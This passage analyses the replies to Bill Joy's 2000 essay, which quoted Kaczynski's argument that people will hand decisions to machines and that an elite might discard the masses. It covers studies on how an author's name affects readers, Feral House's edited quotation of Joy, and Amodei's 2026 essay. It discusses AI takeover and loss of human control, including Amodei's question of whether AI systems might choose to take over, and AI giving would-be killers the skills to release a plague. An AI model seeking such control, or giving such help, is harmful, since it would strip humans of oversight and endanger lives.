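John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) accused Joy of ignoring society, and they expanded the argument the following year. In May, Tihamer Toth-Fejel went through the essay almost line by line in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). Toth-Fejel was an engineer who had written a master's thesis on self-testing and self-replicating machines and had known Drexler since their student days. Late in the year, *Bill Joy's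 Fears* (Kilty, 2000) set out Joy's claims as premises and answered them one at a time. Kurzweil published his rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (2000), in October.

| Reply | Dependence argument | GNR | Relinquishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Duguid | Not directly | Society will restrain it, and much of it is far off | They look for brakes in society as a whole |
| Toth-Fejel | People can choose not to depend on machines | Self-replicating machines are hard to build, but engineered germs are a real danger | Ignorance is more dangerous than knowledge |
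| Kilty | It is too late to worry | Joy's forecasts have no foundation | He warns against excessive worry but hardly discusses the proposal |
| Kurzweil | Not discussed | The dangers are real | People should give up specific designs, not whole fields |

### "It's too late to worry about this"

Kilty accepts that people depend on machines but sees nothing new in it, since people depended on crops and animals for thousands of years without worrying. He says the Earth could not support its present population without technology, and he could not even publish his complaint without a word processor and a file format somebody else had chosen. He does not find this a great burden.

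This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself. But crops and animals, like the rain in Moen's objection, don't make decisions for people. Kilty's word processor did restrict him, but people at Microsoft had designed the restrictions and could remove them. Kilty therefore leaves out the step that makes Kaczynski's argument frightening, in which the decisions become too complex for any human to make.

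Kilty has a stronger reply to the claim that a tiny elite would control the machines. He says that politicians, who depend on voters, would insist on belonging to that elite. He also doubts that the masses would become superfluous, because American employers were struggling to find enough workers in 2000. But that shortage is weak evidence about a world in which machines do everything better than people, which is the only world the passage describes.

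Kilty also mixed up who said what. He attributed the worry about the elite to Joy and wrote that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking. Joy had said that he was not a Luddite, and the phrase "New Luddite" came from Kurzweil's heading.

Toth-Fejel denies that dependence is inevitable. He says people have a choice as long as they do not suffer from "greed, laziness, or pride", and he gives the Amish as an example. He adds that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it into machines could also make people more intelligent, which is close to Kurzweil's idea of merger.

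The Amish are a useful example because their communities accept some technologies and refuse others. But they are a small minority in a country that does not share their restraint, and they benefit from its courts and hospitals. Their success doesn't show that a whole country could do the same while competing with others. Toth-Fejel's condition is also too demanding, because few populations are free of greed, laziness and pride. Nor would meeting it be enough, because the people Kaczynski describes don't need those vices to let machines decide for them. A conscientious doctor might leave a diagnosis to a machine because it was more often right.

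Toth-Fejel mainly objects that Joy accepted a false idea of what people are worth. He compares the passage's phrase for people who no longer work, "a useless burden", to the language of the Nazis. He is right that a person's value does not depend on work. But Kaczynski was describing how people might look to a ruling elite, and a ruthless elite need not share Toth-Fejel's ethics.

Joy, too, relied on people's ability to choose. *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, an online post (T0Morrow, 2000), quotes his answer when the magazine invited him to criticize Moravec's views. Joy said that people had designed the Constitution and the economic system, so they could choose what was in their interest whether or not it served "someone's notion of profit or destiny". He gave a social safety net as an example.

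This is the closest Joy comes to answering the dependence argument, but it does not address Kaczynski's point that people's sensible choices could add up to an outcome nobody had chosen. T0Morrow objected that Joy misunderstood spontaneous orders, which are systems that arise from many people's actions without a designer. If much of the economy arose that way, it is an example of the kind of drift Joy needed to rule out. The Constitution is better evidence for Joy's side, since a small group of people deliberately wrote it.

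### Would the technologies work?

Many of the replies concern feasibility. Toth-Fejel points out that the mathematician John von Neumann had described the logic of a self-replicating machine half a century earlier and nobody had built one. A 1980 NASA study suggested that building one might be easy but could not prove it. Toth-Fejel thinks engineers could also design such machines to copy themselves only under certain conditions, so that malice would be a greater danger than accident. He makes an important exception for engineered microbes, to which he says people are deeply, though temporarily, vulnerable.

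Brown and Duguid were skeptical for similar reasons. Drexler and another nanotechnologist, Ralph Merkle, had worked with them at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where simulations showed that molecular devices were possible in theory. But nobody had explained in detail how to get from the simulations to working machines. Brown and Duguid also thought robots could not learn in any significant way and were nowhere near a five-year-old's command of language. Computers can now converse fluently, so that part of their reply is outdated.

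Kurzweil agreed with Joy on feasibility. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had argued that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone copy themselves. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil called this argument shortsighted, although he and Dertouzos both rejected relinquishment.

None of this weakens the dependence argument much. The argument requires machines that make better decisions than people, but those machines don't have to reproduce or be robots.

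### Society as a brake

Brown and Duguid compare Joy to the people who predicted in the 1950s that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. Those forecasters had "tunnel vision" because they looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they add that experts in 1974 still expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100.

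Genetic engineering was already meeting the same resistance. Consumers boycotted modified foods, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn turned up in other crops.

These cases count against Kaczynski's claim that people cannot reject one part of technology without losing the rest. Americans largely stopped ordering nuclear plants and kept their electricity, partly because they could burn coal and gas instead. People may find it harder to give up a technology that has no substitute.

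The cases are less reassuring about Joy's fears. A boycott can ruin a seed company, but it would not deter a terrorist, who has no customers. The same forces might not prevent dependence on machines either. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were visible disasters that people could protest against. In Kaczynski's account, people would mostly see machines produce better results, so the customers and voters whom Brown and Duguid expect to slow technology down might well demand more of it.

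Brown and Duguid nevertheless thought Joy's warning was useful. They compare him to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. Both, they say, helped prevent what they predicted by alarming people into action. This is doubtful in Malthus's case, since better farming probably did far more than his warning to prevent starvation. In the longer reply, they argue that individual scientists refusing dangerous work are a weak defense against a threat as large as the one Joy describes, and that new technologies may need new institutions.

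### How much should people give up?

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil says that he helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and often defends him against skeptics, but he objects to Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields. He argues that this would deny treatments to people with cancer and drive research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. Nanotechnology would be especially hard to stop, he says, because it simply results from an industry-wide trend toward smaller parts.

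George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, also attacked relinquishment in "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", an article he wrote with Richard Vigilante, published in the American Spectator in March 2001.

Kurzweil instead proposes "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supports a proposed guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that engineers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggests banning replicating machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

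These rules might prevent many accidents. They would do less against malice, because someone who could build the safe version might also be able to build one with the instructions inside. Kurzweil expects defenses to deal with such people. He cites computer viruses, whose harm he puts at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks, and argues that people would respond even more vigorously to a deadly threat. But the owner of an infected computer can erase it and start again, while even a vigorous response to a plague may come too late for the first victims.

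Kurzweil also quotes paragraph 121 again and still agrees that the benefits and risks of technology are entangled, which seems to conflict with his plan to separate them. He could answer that they are entangled in whole fields but not in particular designs, so a society could keep nanotechnology and ban one kind of machine. He describes his disagreement with Joy as one about how finely to divide technology. Joy had written of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", so the two may have disagreed less than the dispute suggested.

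Kurzweil does not mention the dependence argument in this reply, but his reason for continuing technological progress is very similar to Kaczynski's reason why people could not switch off the machines. Kurzweil says that nations and companies that gave up such progress would commit "economic suicide".

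## Does it matter who wrote the passage?

Kaczynski's authorship doesn't affect whether the dependence argument is sound, because readers can check its steps themselves. It does matter for a few claims that readers would have to take on his word, and it helps explain what some of his phrases mean. It also raises a moral question about quoting him, because he killed people to get readers and quoting him gets him more of them.

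### Joy's friends and the anonymous quiz

Before Joy published the passage, he handed his friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the quotation, and watched their reaction as they discovered who had written it. This is delayed naming, in which readers finish a quotation before they learn the author's name. Kurzweil's layout had delayed the name for Joy, perhaps by accident, and Joy deliberately repeated the effect with his friends. His *Wired* article also gives Kaczynski's name only after the whole passage.

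Joy doesn't say how many friends he showed the passage to, or what they thought of it before and after learning who wrote it. He reports only Danny Hillis's answer, which was a response to Kurzweil's idea of merging with robots.

Jason Crawford ran a similar test in 2023 on his blog, The Roots of Progress. On 27 April he posted part of the passage without a name and asked readers to guess the author without looking it up. He told them he had changed a handful of words to update it. On 9 May, the blog's *Quote quiz answer* named Kaczynski and printed a longer, unaltered extract. The Roots of Progress newsletter *What I've been reading, May 2023* repeated the answer.

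Crawford had replaced "machines" with "AI" throughout, which made the text look recent. His cut probably mattered more. The quiz began partway through paragraph 173, after Kaczynski's opening supposition that machines can do everything better than people, so readers could easily take the argument for a forecast about AI in general. The longer extract restored the supposition but stopped before paragraph 174, leaving out the part about the elite.

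Only a few readers commented in one discussion of the quiz. One looked the quotation up, and another correctly named Kaczynski. A third gave odds before checking:

| Guess | Odds |
|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky or another early AI researcher | 20% |
| Whoever first wrote a paper on superintelligence | 18% |
| Alan Turing | 15% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, early in his career | 8% |
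| None of these | 39% |

The answer astonished this reader, who had thought that Kaczynski simply disliked technological progress in general.

Crawford said he was interested in the argument's history and wasn't trying to discredit it by associating it with a terrorist, because people should evaluate ideas on their merits. Kaczynski had made the argument long before modern neural networks, and others had made a version of it before there were computers, so nobody needs evidence from modern AI to arrive at it. This is true, but Kaczynski had never seen an intelligent machine, so he could not have based his argument on how such machines behave.

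### What such a test can show

Suppose a reader agrees with the passage, learns who wrote it, and immediately changes her mind. The argument hasn't changed, so she has learned that the name affects her judgment. She may still have a good reason to reread the passage more carefully.

The test can't show that the argument is sound, because people often agree with bad arguments when they don't know who made them.

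People still make assumptions about the author when they read an anonymous text. Joy, a famous computer scientist, had just handed his friends a book by a famous inventor, so they probably expected the passage's author to be respectable. The reader who gave odds on Crawford's quiz thought mostly of eminent scientists. When readers learn the author's name only afterward, part of the shock comes from the contrast with the author they had imagined.

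To measure the effect of Kaczynski's name, an experimenter would have to give the passage to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one of them who wrote it, and compare their opinions. Neither Joy nor Crawford did this or claimed to be running an experiment. Joy was also watching his friends, so any who had just praised the passage aloud might have gone on defending it to avoid looking foolish.

### When an author's record is evidence

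Accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A source's record is sometimes relevant, though. If a witness says he saw the accused at the station, the jury can't check this by thinking about it, so it matters whether the witness has lied before. But if he argues that the accused could not have caught the train because it left before the murder, the jury can look at the timetable.

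The dependence argument is almost entirely of the second kind, because Kaczynski doesn't claim to have any private information. Readers can judge whether people would leave decisions to machines by considering what they would do themselves. Someone else could also make the argument. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, warned in a newspaper letter that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day. If his warning was reasonable, it was still reasonable after a murderer developed it further.

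Readers have to rely on Kaczynski's word more in paragraph 177, where he says he can think of no better alternative to the bleak futures he describes, because they can't tell how hard he looked for one. By 1995 he had been attacking people for seventeen years, and a tolerable future for industrial society would have meant that he had killed three people for nothing. This gave him a strong motive not to find one, so his failure to think of an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

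Crawford endorsed a 2009 rebuttal of the manifesto by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who relied heavily on Kaczynski's life. Kelly argued that technology gives most people more freedom than it takes away. He pointed out that Kaczynski spent 25 years in a dirty, smoky cabin full of things he had bought, including boots, snowshoes and plastic buckets. Kaczynski's reliance on factory goods is fair evidence about the life he recommended, because he had tried it. But it doesn't weaken the dependence argument, and if anything is a small example of dependence, since he hated the industrial system and still bought from it.

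Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane", but that doesn't settle whether his reasoning was good. Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics* quotes James Q. Wilson's remark that if the manifesto was the work of a madman, then Rousseau, Paine and Marx were scarcely more sane. Moen thinks Wilson's praise is exaggerated but agrees that ideas can be worth discussing even if they motivate violence.

### Experiments with names

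Psychologists have long studied how an author's name affects readers. In 1936 Irving Lorge published an experiment in which people rated how much they agreed with dozens of short quotations, then later rated the same quotations under different names. They also rated how much they respected the people named. They tended to agree more with a statement when Lorge credited it to someone they respected. For example, Americans liked Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" better under his name than under Lenin's.

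In 1948, Solomon Asch disputed the idea that people judge the name and ignore the words. He argued that people disagreed about the remark partly because they understood it differently. When he asked students what it meant, those who believed Jefferson had written it tended to think of peaceful political agitation, while those who believed Lenin had written it thought of revolution.

Asch's students were fairly sensible, since a short remark is ambiguous and its author is a clue to its meaning. But the clue can mislead, as it did for students who thought Jefferson meant peaceful agitation. He was writing in 1787 about an armed uprising of farmers in Massachusetts, so their interpretation was too mild.

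In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch also doubted that people are as easily led as such studies implied. He suggested that subjects who seemed gullible may have been giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. He questioned the assumption that anyone can "sell" or "unsell" an idea regardless of its merits.

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss used longer texts in an experiment they published in 1951. They gave Yale students articles on four topics and credited each article either to a source the students trusted or to one they distrusted. The students answered questions about their opinions before reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later. The table gives the share of students who moved toward the article's position immediately after reading, minus the share who moved away from it.

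| Topic | Trusted source | Change | Distrusted source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A popular picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Whether atomic submarines were feasible | The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Who was to blame for a steel shortage | A government planning bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
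| The future of movie theaters | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A movie gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The comparison covered only 61 students, so the individual rows mean little. For example, the 36 percent for Oppenheimer is nine of 25 students. The overall difference is still large, but students learned about as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones.

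After four weeks the difference had disappeared. The change had fallen to about 12 percent for the trusted sources and risen to about 14 percent for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call the rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students could still name the source if asked, but no longer connected it with what they had read.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it occurs mainly under certain conditions. It was stronger when the arguments made a strong first impression, when readers were able and motivated to think about them, and when readers learned that the source was untrustworthy only after reading the message.

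Joy named Kaczynski only after quoting the passage, which meets the last of these conditions, and many of his readers probably met the others. Some of them may therefore have recoiled at Kaczynski's name but found the argument more persuasive a month later. But people forget a gossip columnist more easily than the Unabomber, and the surprise of learning his name after reading the passage may have made readers more likely than usual to remember who wrote it.

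The older experiments apply only partly to the passage. Lorge's quotations gave readers little besides a name, whereas Kaczynski gives about 600 words of reasons. Hovland and Weiss's articles were closer in length, but few students could have checked whether an atomic submarine would work, so they had good reason to trust Oppenheimer over *Pravda*. The students also distrusted sources for being ignorant or biased, but people recoil from Kaczynski because he was a murderer. None of these experiments tested that reason.

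Asch's point about meaning probably applies best. Someone who knows that Kaczynski despised leftists will hear the sarcasm in "soft-hearted liberals" and is less likely to think he admired the good shepherds of paragraph 174. The name can also lead readers to the rest of the manifesto, where he explains the power process. But a reader who thinks only of the bombs may see a threat in the passage, though it never calls for violence.

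### Does quoting a killer reward him?

Joy condemned Kaczynski as soon as he named him. He wrote that he was "no apologist" for the man whose bomb had gravely injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. He found it difficult to admit that he saw merit in the reasoning. But he thought calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not dismiss the argument, and he felt compelled to confront it.

Joy's footnote gives Gelernter's view of the newspapers' decision to publish the manifesto in 1995. Gelernter thought that publishing it would be giving in to terrorism, and that the bomber might be lying when he promised to stop. But he also thought that publication might end the killing and that someone might recognize the author, which is what happened. He still opposed publication, though he ended with "I guess."

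Joy says he agrees with Gelernter, yet he reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto in a national magazine. This is not quite a contradiction. In 1995 the bomber was free and threatening to kill again unless the manifesto was published. By 2000 he was in prison for life, anyone could find the manifesto on the web, and no lives depended on whether *Wired* printed it.

The objection still applies despite these differences, because it is also that quoting Kaczynski might encourage others to kill for publicity. Kaczynski had written that he killed to get his message before the public, and few people would have read the passage if he hadn't killed anyone. Someone else with a manifesto might notice that a murderer's ideas had appeared in *Wired* as a serious contribution to a debate. Joy could reply that Kaczynski was already famous, so one more quotation made little difference. This is true,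 but everyone who quotes Kaczynski can say the same, and together they give him the audience he killed to get.

Moen accepts that nobody should help make violence an effective way to spread ideas, but he thinks discussing Kaczynski's views is justified because they are already well known. He thinks the worst situation is one in which many people know the ideas and nobody criticizes them carefully. He also believes that showing terrorists where their reasoning fails can discourage some of them more effectively than condemnation or threats.

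He offers no evidence for this last claim, and discussion can also win admirers for a terrorist. Moen himself mentions the philosopher David Skrbina, who exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and called him "a revolutionary for our time", but did not endorse his violence.

Moen's defense also suits his own article better than Joy's essay. Moen sets out Kaczynski's argument to find its mistakes. Joy quotes the passage at length, says it has some merit, and moves on to unintended consequences without testing its reasoning. If careful criticism is what justifies giving Kaczynski more readers, Joy offers too little of it.

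### Guilt by association

Another objection is that quoting the passage damages the quoter's own cause, much as Molly, Kurzweil's invented reader, thought it would discredit the Luddites. Before the answer to Crawford's quiz appeared, one reader had a similar suspicion and asked whether the quiz was meant to cast doubt on the view or to make its author look sensible.

The suspicion was reasonable, because people have used Kaczynski's name this way. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put his face on a billboard near Chicago beside the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" The institute withdrew the billboard within about a day, after protests. Kaczynski's belief in global warming is no evidence against it, since he also believed many things that everyone believes.

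The same reply defends Joy's argument, but it doesn't show that quoting Kaczynski was wise. A careless reader might dismiss everything Joy said about engineered diseases because a terrorist appears on the first page. Joy could have made the dependence argument in his own words and acknowledged Kaczynski in a note. That would have been honest, given the killer less prominence, and let readers judge the reasoning without the shock of his name.

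But Joy seems to have wanted the shock. He had watched his friends react to it, and he kept the same order in *Wired*. This is a little awkward, because he asked readers to consider the argument despite its author but presented it in a way that made the author the most memorable thing about it.

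## Who has repeated the passage since 2000, and from which source?

The fullest later reprint of the passage is in Kaczynski's collected writings, which include the whole manifesto. Most other writers who drew on Kurzweil or Joy took something else from them, such as Kurzweil's views on terrorism, Joy's reaction to the passage, or Joy's fear of what small groups might do. An exception is Jason Crawford, who used part of the passage in his anonymous quiz in 2023. Joy's essay has been on the web since 2000, so many more people must have copied the passage, too many to list.

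### What readers took from Kurzweil and Joy

In 2001 a blogger reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* copied out the part of Kurzweil's conversation with Molly about whether terrorism works. People who saw only the post learned that a moderate version of Kaczynski's views might be legitimate, but not what those views were.

Afflictor's *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once*, an undated blog post, introduces Joy's essay as the work of a man disturbed to find himself agreeing with a terrorist. The blogger correctly attributes the passage to Kaczynski, but doesn't mention in the introduction that Joy found it in Kurzweil's book. The post then quotes a later part of the essay, on why people accept new technology so readily. The blogger also makes Joy's agreement sound broader than it was, saying that he agreed with Kaczynski's concerns for the future of humankind. Joy had seen "some merit" in the reasoning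 of one passage.

Other writers discussed Joy's forecasts and his remedy, relinquishment. In 2008 Lucas Graves reported in *Wired*'s fifteenth-anniversary issue that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not yet reached the stage Joy feared. Two years later the law professor John McGinnis argued that relinquishment would fail for artificial intelligence because governments could easily hide the work and nobody could verify a ban. Both are fair replies to Joy, but neither addresses the dependence argument. If anything, McGinnis's point strengthens that argument, since people who cannot stop the development of intelligent machines will have more opportunities to depend on them.

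Joel Garreau, who had reported Joy's warning for the Washington Post, devoted much of his book *Radical Evolution* (2005) to Joy and Kurzweil. He described Kurzweil's expectations in a chapter called "Heaven" and Joy's fears in one called "Hell". Kurzweil had given Joy the passage that troubled him most, though the chapter titles make the two men sound like simple opposites.

Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s first executive editor, used the manifesto itself as his source. He expanded his 2009 rebuttal into "The Unabomber Was Right", a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly quotes Kaczynski at length, but he argues mainly about freedom and about technology as a single self-sustaining system, subjects Kaczynski discusses well before paragraph 172. Someone who reads all 232 paragraphs may not think the ones about intelligent machines are the most important.

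### How Joy's reaction became a commendation

Kaczynski's first book of collected writings was *The Road to Revolution* (2008). A Swiss publisher printed only 400 copies in English, along with a French edition. One afterword, by Dr. Patrick Barriot, is titled "Why the Future Needs Ted Kaczynski", evidently a play on Joy's title.

Barriot's piece is missing from the enlarged edition that Feral House published in the United States in 2010 as *Technological Slavery*. But Joy himself appears at the front of that edition, in the publisher's note. To support the claim that technophiles had "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, the publisher prints what looks like a continuous paragraph from Joy's *Wired* essay. In fact, it is an edited selection:

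| What Joy wrote in *Wired* | What Feral House did with it |
|---|---|
| He is "no apologist" for Kaczynski, who killed three people and gravely injured his friend David Gelernter | Began the quotation just after this |
| He felt he could easily have been the next target | Kept it |
| Kaczynski's actions were "murderous" and "criminally insane" | Cut it without an ellipsis |
| Kaczynski is clearly a Luddite, but saying so does not dismiss his argument | Kept it |
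| He saw some merit in the reasoning in "this single passage" | Changed the last three words to "[Kaczynski's writing]" |
| He felt compelled to confront the passage, and discusses unintended consequences | Cut it without an ellipsis |
| He handed friends Kurzweil's book and watched them discover who had written the quotation | Kept it |

The publisher used one ellipsis, after "dismiss his argument", where Joy had a semicolon. No words are missing there.

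The bracketed change is the most misleading, because readers usually expect words in brackets to keep the meaning of the words they replace. Joy conceded that a passage of about 600 words had some merit. In the publisher's version, he concedes this about Kaczynski's writing in general, and the quotation appears at the front of a book of more than 400 pages that includes essays on revolutionary strategy.

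Feral House begins its note with Kaczynski's convictions, states that he killed people, and says it does not mean to justify the crimes. But it leaves out Joy's judgment of them, so Joy sounds much friendlier to Kaczynski than he was.

The publisher also names Kurzweil as an admirer but doesn't quote him. This is odd, because Kurzweil had praised much of the manifesto and would have been the better person to quote.

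Kaczynski probably had nothing to do with the commendation. In an author's note dated December 2009, he says he has no control over how the book is promoted and expects to find some of the promotion offensive.

*Technological Slavery* prints the passage in context, with paragraphs 171 and 175 around it. Kaczynski says this version of the manifesto differs from his manuscript only in trivial matters such as spelling and punctuation. If so, it is the best printed text for checking the variants that Kurzweil and Joy share, and better than the Post's web version. The book's bibliography does not help trace those variants, because it lists Joy's essay and two later works by Kurzweil but omits *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book mentions that title only in the words the publisher took from Joy.

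### What Kaczynski said about Joy

In the foreword to the same book, Kaczynski claims that technological progress is leading to inevitable disaster and that this is "not an eccentric opinion". He names three people who fear the consequences of such progress, Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner, and points out that none of them is a radical. He thinks the fears of Joy and Rees deserve particular weight because men who have devoted their lives to technology are unlikely to fear it without good reason.

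Kaczynski calls Joy's essay "now famous" but doesn't mention that it quotes him. Joy's fear of intelligent machines came partly from Kaczynski's passage, so the essay can't independently confirm what the passage claims. Because Kaczynski leaves out the quotation, readers might suppose that Joy reached his conclusions independently.

Only part of Joy's testimony has this defect. Kaczynski cites the three writers mainly on physical disaster, and Joy's fears of such a disaster came from other sources. Even for the idea of machines replacing people, Joy also relied on Moravec.

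Kaczynski also leaves out Joy's remedy. He goes on to argue that nobody can control the long-term development of technology and that only the collapse of technological society can prevent a greater disaster. He says he knows of no conventionally published writer who has explicitly accepted this conclusion, and he blames timidity. But Joy rejected the conclusion because he disagreed with one of Kaczynski's premises, not because he was timid. He thought people could still give up only the most dangerous technologies.

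In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2020) again lists Joy's essay among the works cited, along with Kelly's *What Technology Wants* and Bill McKibben's *Enough*, a 2003 book against the genetic engineering of humans. The index has a long entry for Kurzweil and none for Joy. That doesn't prove Kaczynski ignored Joy in the text, because the index also omits Kelly, whom Kaczynski attacks by name.

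### Kurzweil as an opponent

Kurzweil had quoted Kaczynski with considerable respect, but in his attack on "the techies" in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski portrays Kurzweil as a man intoxicated by a vision of conquering the universe as an immortal machine. He compares such beliefs to a religion, which he calls "Technianity". Its Judgment Day is the Singularity, the moment when technological progress is supposed to become explosively fast, and its elect are the techies.

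This comparison doesn't refute Kurzweil, since a forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still come true. Kaczynski's argument about competition is more serious, and he uses it to revise the passage Kurzweil had quoted. He calls governments, companies and similar organizations "self-propagating systems", because they act mainly to survive and spread. He then argues as follows:

1. These systems compete, so a system that gives up an advantage for the sake of kindness tends to lose.
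2. They look after some people who are useless to them, such as the old and the disabled, because they still need most people and cannot afford to make them resentful.
3. Machines will eventually make the technical decisions that the systems need, at lower cost than people.
4. The systems will then gain nothing by looking after anyone, and the ones that get rid of people will do better.

Kaczynski expects this to happen abruptly or "in a series of stages so that the risk of rebellion will be minimized".

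In paragraph 174 of the manifesto, the fate of the masses depends on the character of the elite, and a kind elite would keep them alive. Kaczynski later argues in *Anti-Tech Revolution* that a kind elite would lose to a ruthless one, and that even the ruthless one would survive only while it was useful. The manifesto passage also supposes that machines can do everything better than people, whereas in the book they only have to make better technical decisions and don't need to be capable of art, tact or conversation. Kaczynski doubts that the leading systems will ever need machines with general intelligence.

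In the new version, Kaczynski answers the objection that an elite might be humane, but his argument depends heavily on the first step. Governments do restrain competition by taxing companies and forbidding child labor, and countries that do so have not generally lost out to countries that don't. Kaczynski could reply that such countries still need healthy and educated workers, so treating people well also helps these countries compete. His evidence that superfluous people are already being treated worse is much weaker. He cites cuts to pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe, but governments had other reasons for these cuts, including aging populations and debts from the 2008 financial crisis.

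Kaczynski later tried to improve this argument, so anyone who quotes only the passage is quoting an earlier version. Unlike Kurzweil in 1999 and Joy in 2000, later writers could have known this.

### Credit to the wrong writer

People often credit an idea to the writer in whose work they first met it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the "palimpsestic syndrome" in *On the Shoulders of Giants* (1965), after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and reused so that new text covers the old. His main example was Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Merton traced the image back to Bernard of Chartres, a twelfth-century teacher, though many people credit it to Newton.

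Kevin Kilty did something similar in his 2000 reply, where he attributed Kaczynski's worry about a tiny elite to Joy. The mistake is easy to make because Joy's essay names Kaczynski so late. In October 2020 the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones cited the essay on Joe Rogan's podcast during a discussion of merging people with machines. A listener who looked it up would soon have found the sentence about an elite that might "exterminate the mass of humanity", but would have had to finish the quotation to learn that Joy had not written it.

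The same could happen to Kurzweil. Goodreads' *The Age of Spiritual Machines Quotes* lists sixteen quotations collected by readers. The passage is not among them, but two are by Arthur C. Clarke and Winston Churchill. The page's heading credits the book and Kurzweil, although Clarke's and Churchill's names follow their words, as they do in the book. The Churchill line, about seeing further forward by looking further back, is also a loose version of what he said in 1944.

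These two lines are short enough for a reader to copy along with the name, but someone who copied a few sentences from the middle of Kaczynski's passage would leave out the name. The Goodreads page has no example of this, but one website is too small a sample to rule it out.

People also make the opposite mistake and credit Kaczynski with words that aren't his. Readers of *Wired* could easily have credited him with Kurzweil's heading. In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski complains that someone had published a whole article in Spanish, on leftists and the state, under his name, though he had not written it. He warns readers not to assume that everything attributed to him is genuine.

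### Joy's essay in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought Joy's essay back into public debate in January 2026. In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei's essay was published on 26 January and recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei quotes Joy's main argument, not the passage by Kaczynski. In the quotation, Joy argues that new technologies will give small groups a power once limited to states. It appears near the start of a section on people who might use AI to cause mass destruction, and the section's title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", is also a phrase from Joy.

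Amodei marks his cuts with ellipses, and one cut removes Joy's claim that self-replication would hugely amplify the destruction. Amodei's own argument depends on skill instead. He thinks few people now have both the ability and the wish to release a plague, because someone who can do it probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career. An AI system that guided people through each step would give the ability to people who want to release a plague but don't know how.

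Amodei's quotation of Joy also has a few small variants like those in the copies of Kaczynski's passage. It lacks the "highly" in Joy's "highly protected information", the "the" in "within the reach" and the "on" in "on to a surprising". None of these differences affects the meaning.

A few paragraphs later, Amodei cites Kaczynski as probably the most famous example of a capable person who did want to kill, describing him as a mathematician with an anti-technological ideology who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. In the main text of the section, Amodei doesn't mention that Joy had also quoted Kaczynski, and he leaves out Kaczynski's argument.

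Joy had anticipated this concern when he remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. Amodei fears that this kind of luck will not last, because AI could give a mathematician who wants to kill people the skills of a virologist.

Amodei reports something close to the third step of the dependence argument when he writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met are "handing over almost all their coding to AI". But he offers this as evidence of how capable the systems have become, not as a danger in itself. When he discusses losing control of AI, he asks whether the systems might choose to take over, whereas Kaczynski's argument in paragraph 173 does not depend on such a choice.

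The table shows what each of the later writers repeated.

| Date | Writer or publisher | What they repeated | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A blogger | Kurzweil's dialogue on terrorism | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| 2010 | Kaczynski, *Technological Slavery* | The passage, within the whole manifesto | His own manuscript |
| 2010 | Feral House | Joy's reaction to the passage | Joy's essay |
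| 2010 | Kelly | Long extracts from the manifesto | The manifesto |
| 2023 | Crawford | Part of the passage, first altered and then unaltered | Kaczynski, whom he named in the answer |
| Undated | Afflictor | Joy's reaction, and a later part of his essay | Joy's essay |
| 2026 | Amodei | Joy on the power of small groups | Joy's essay |

Apart from Kaczynski's own reprint, Crawford's is the only one of these extracts whose source the variants might help to identify. But both variants found only in Joy's text are in paragraph 174, which Crawford left out, so they cannot show whether an extract like his came from Joy or from Kurzweil.

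### The same argument without the passage

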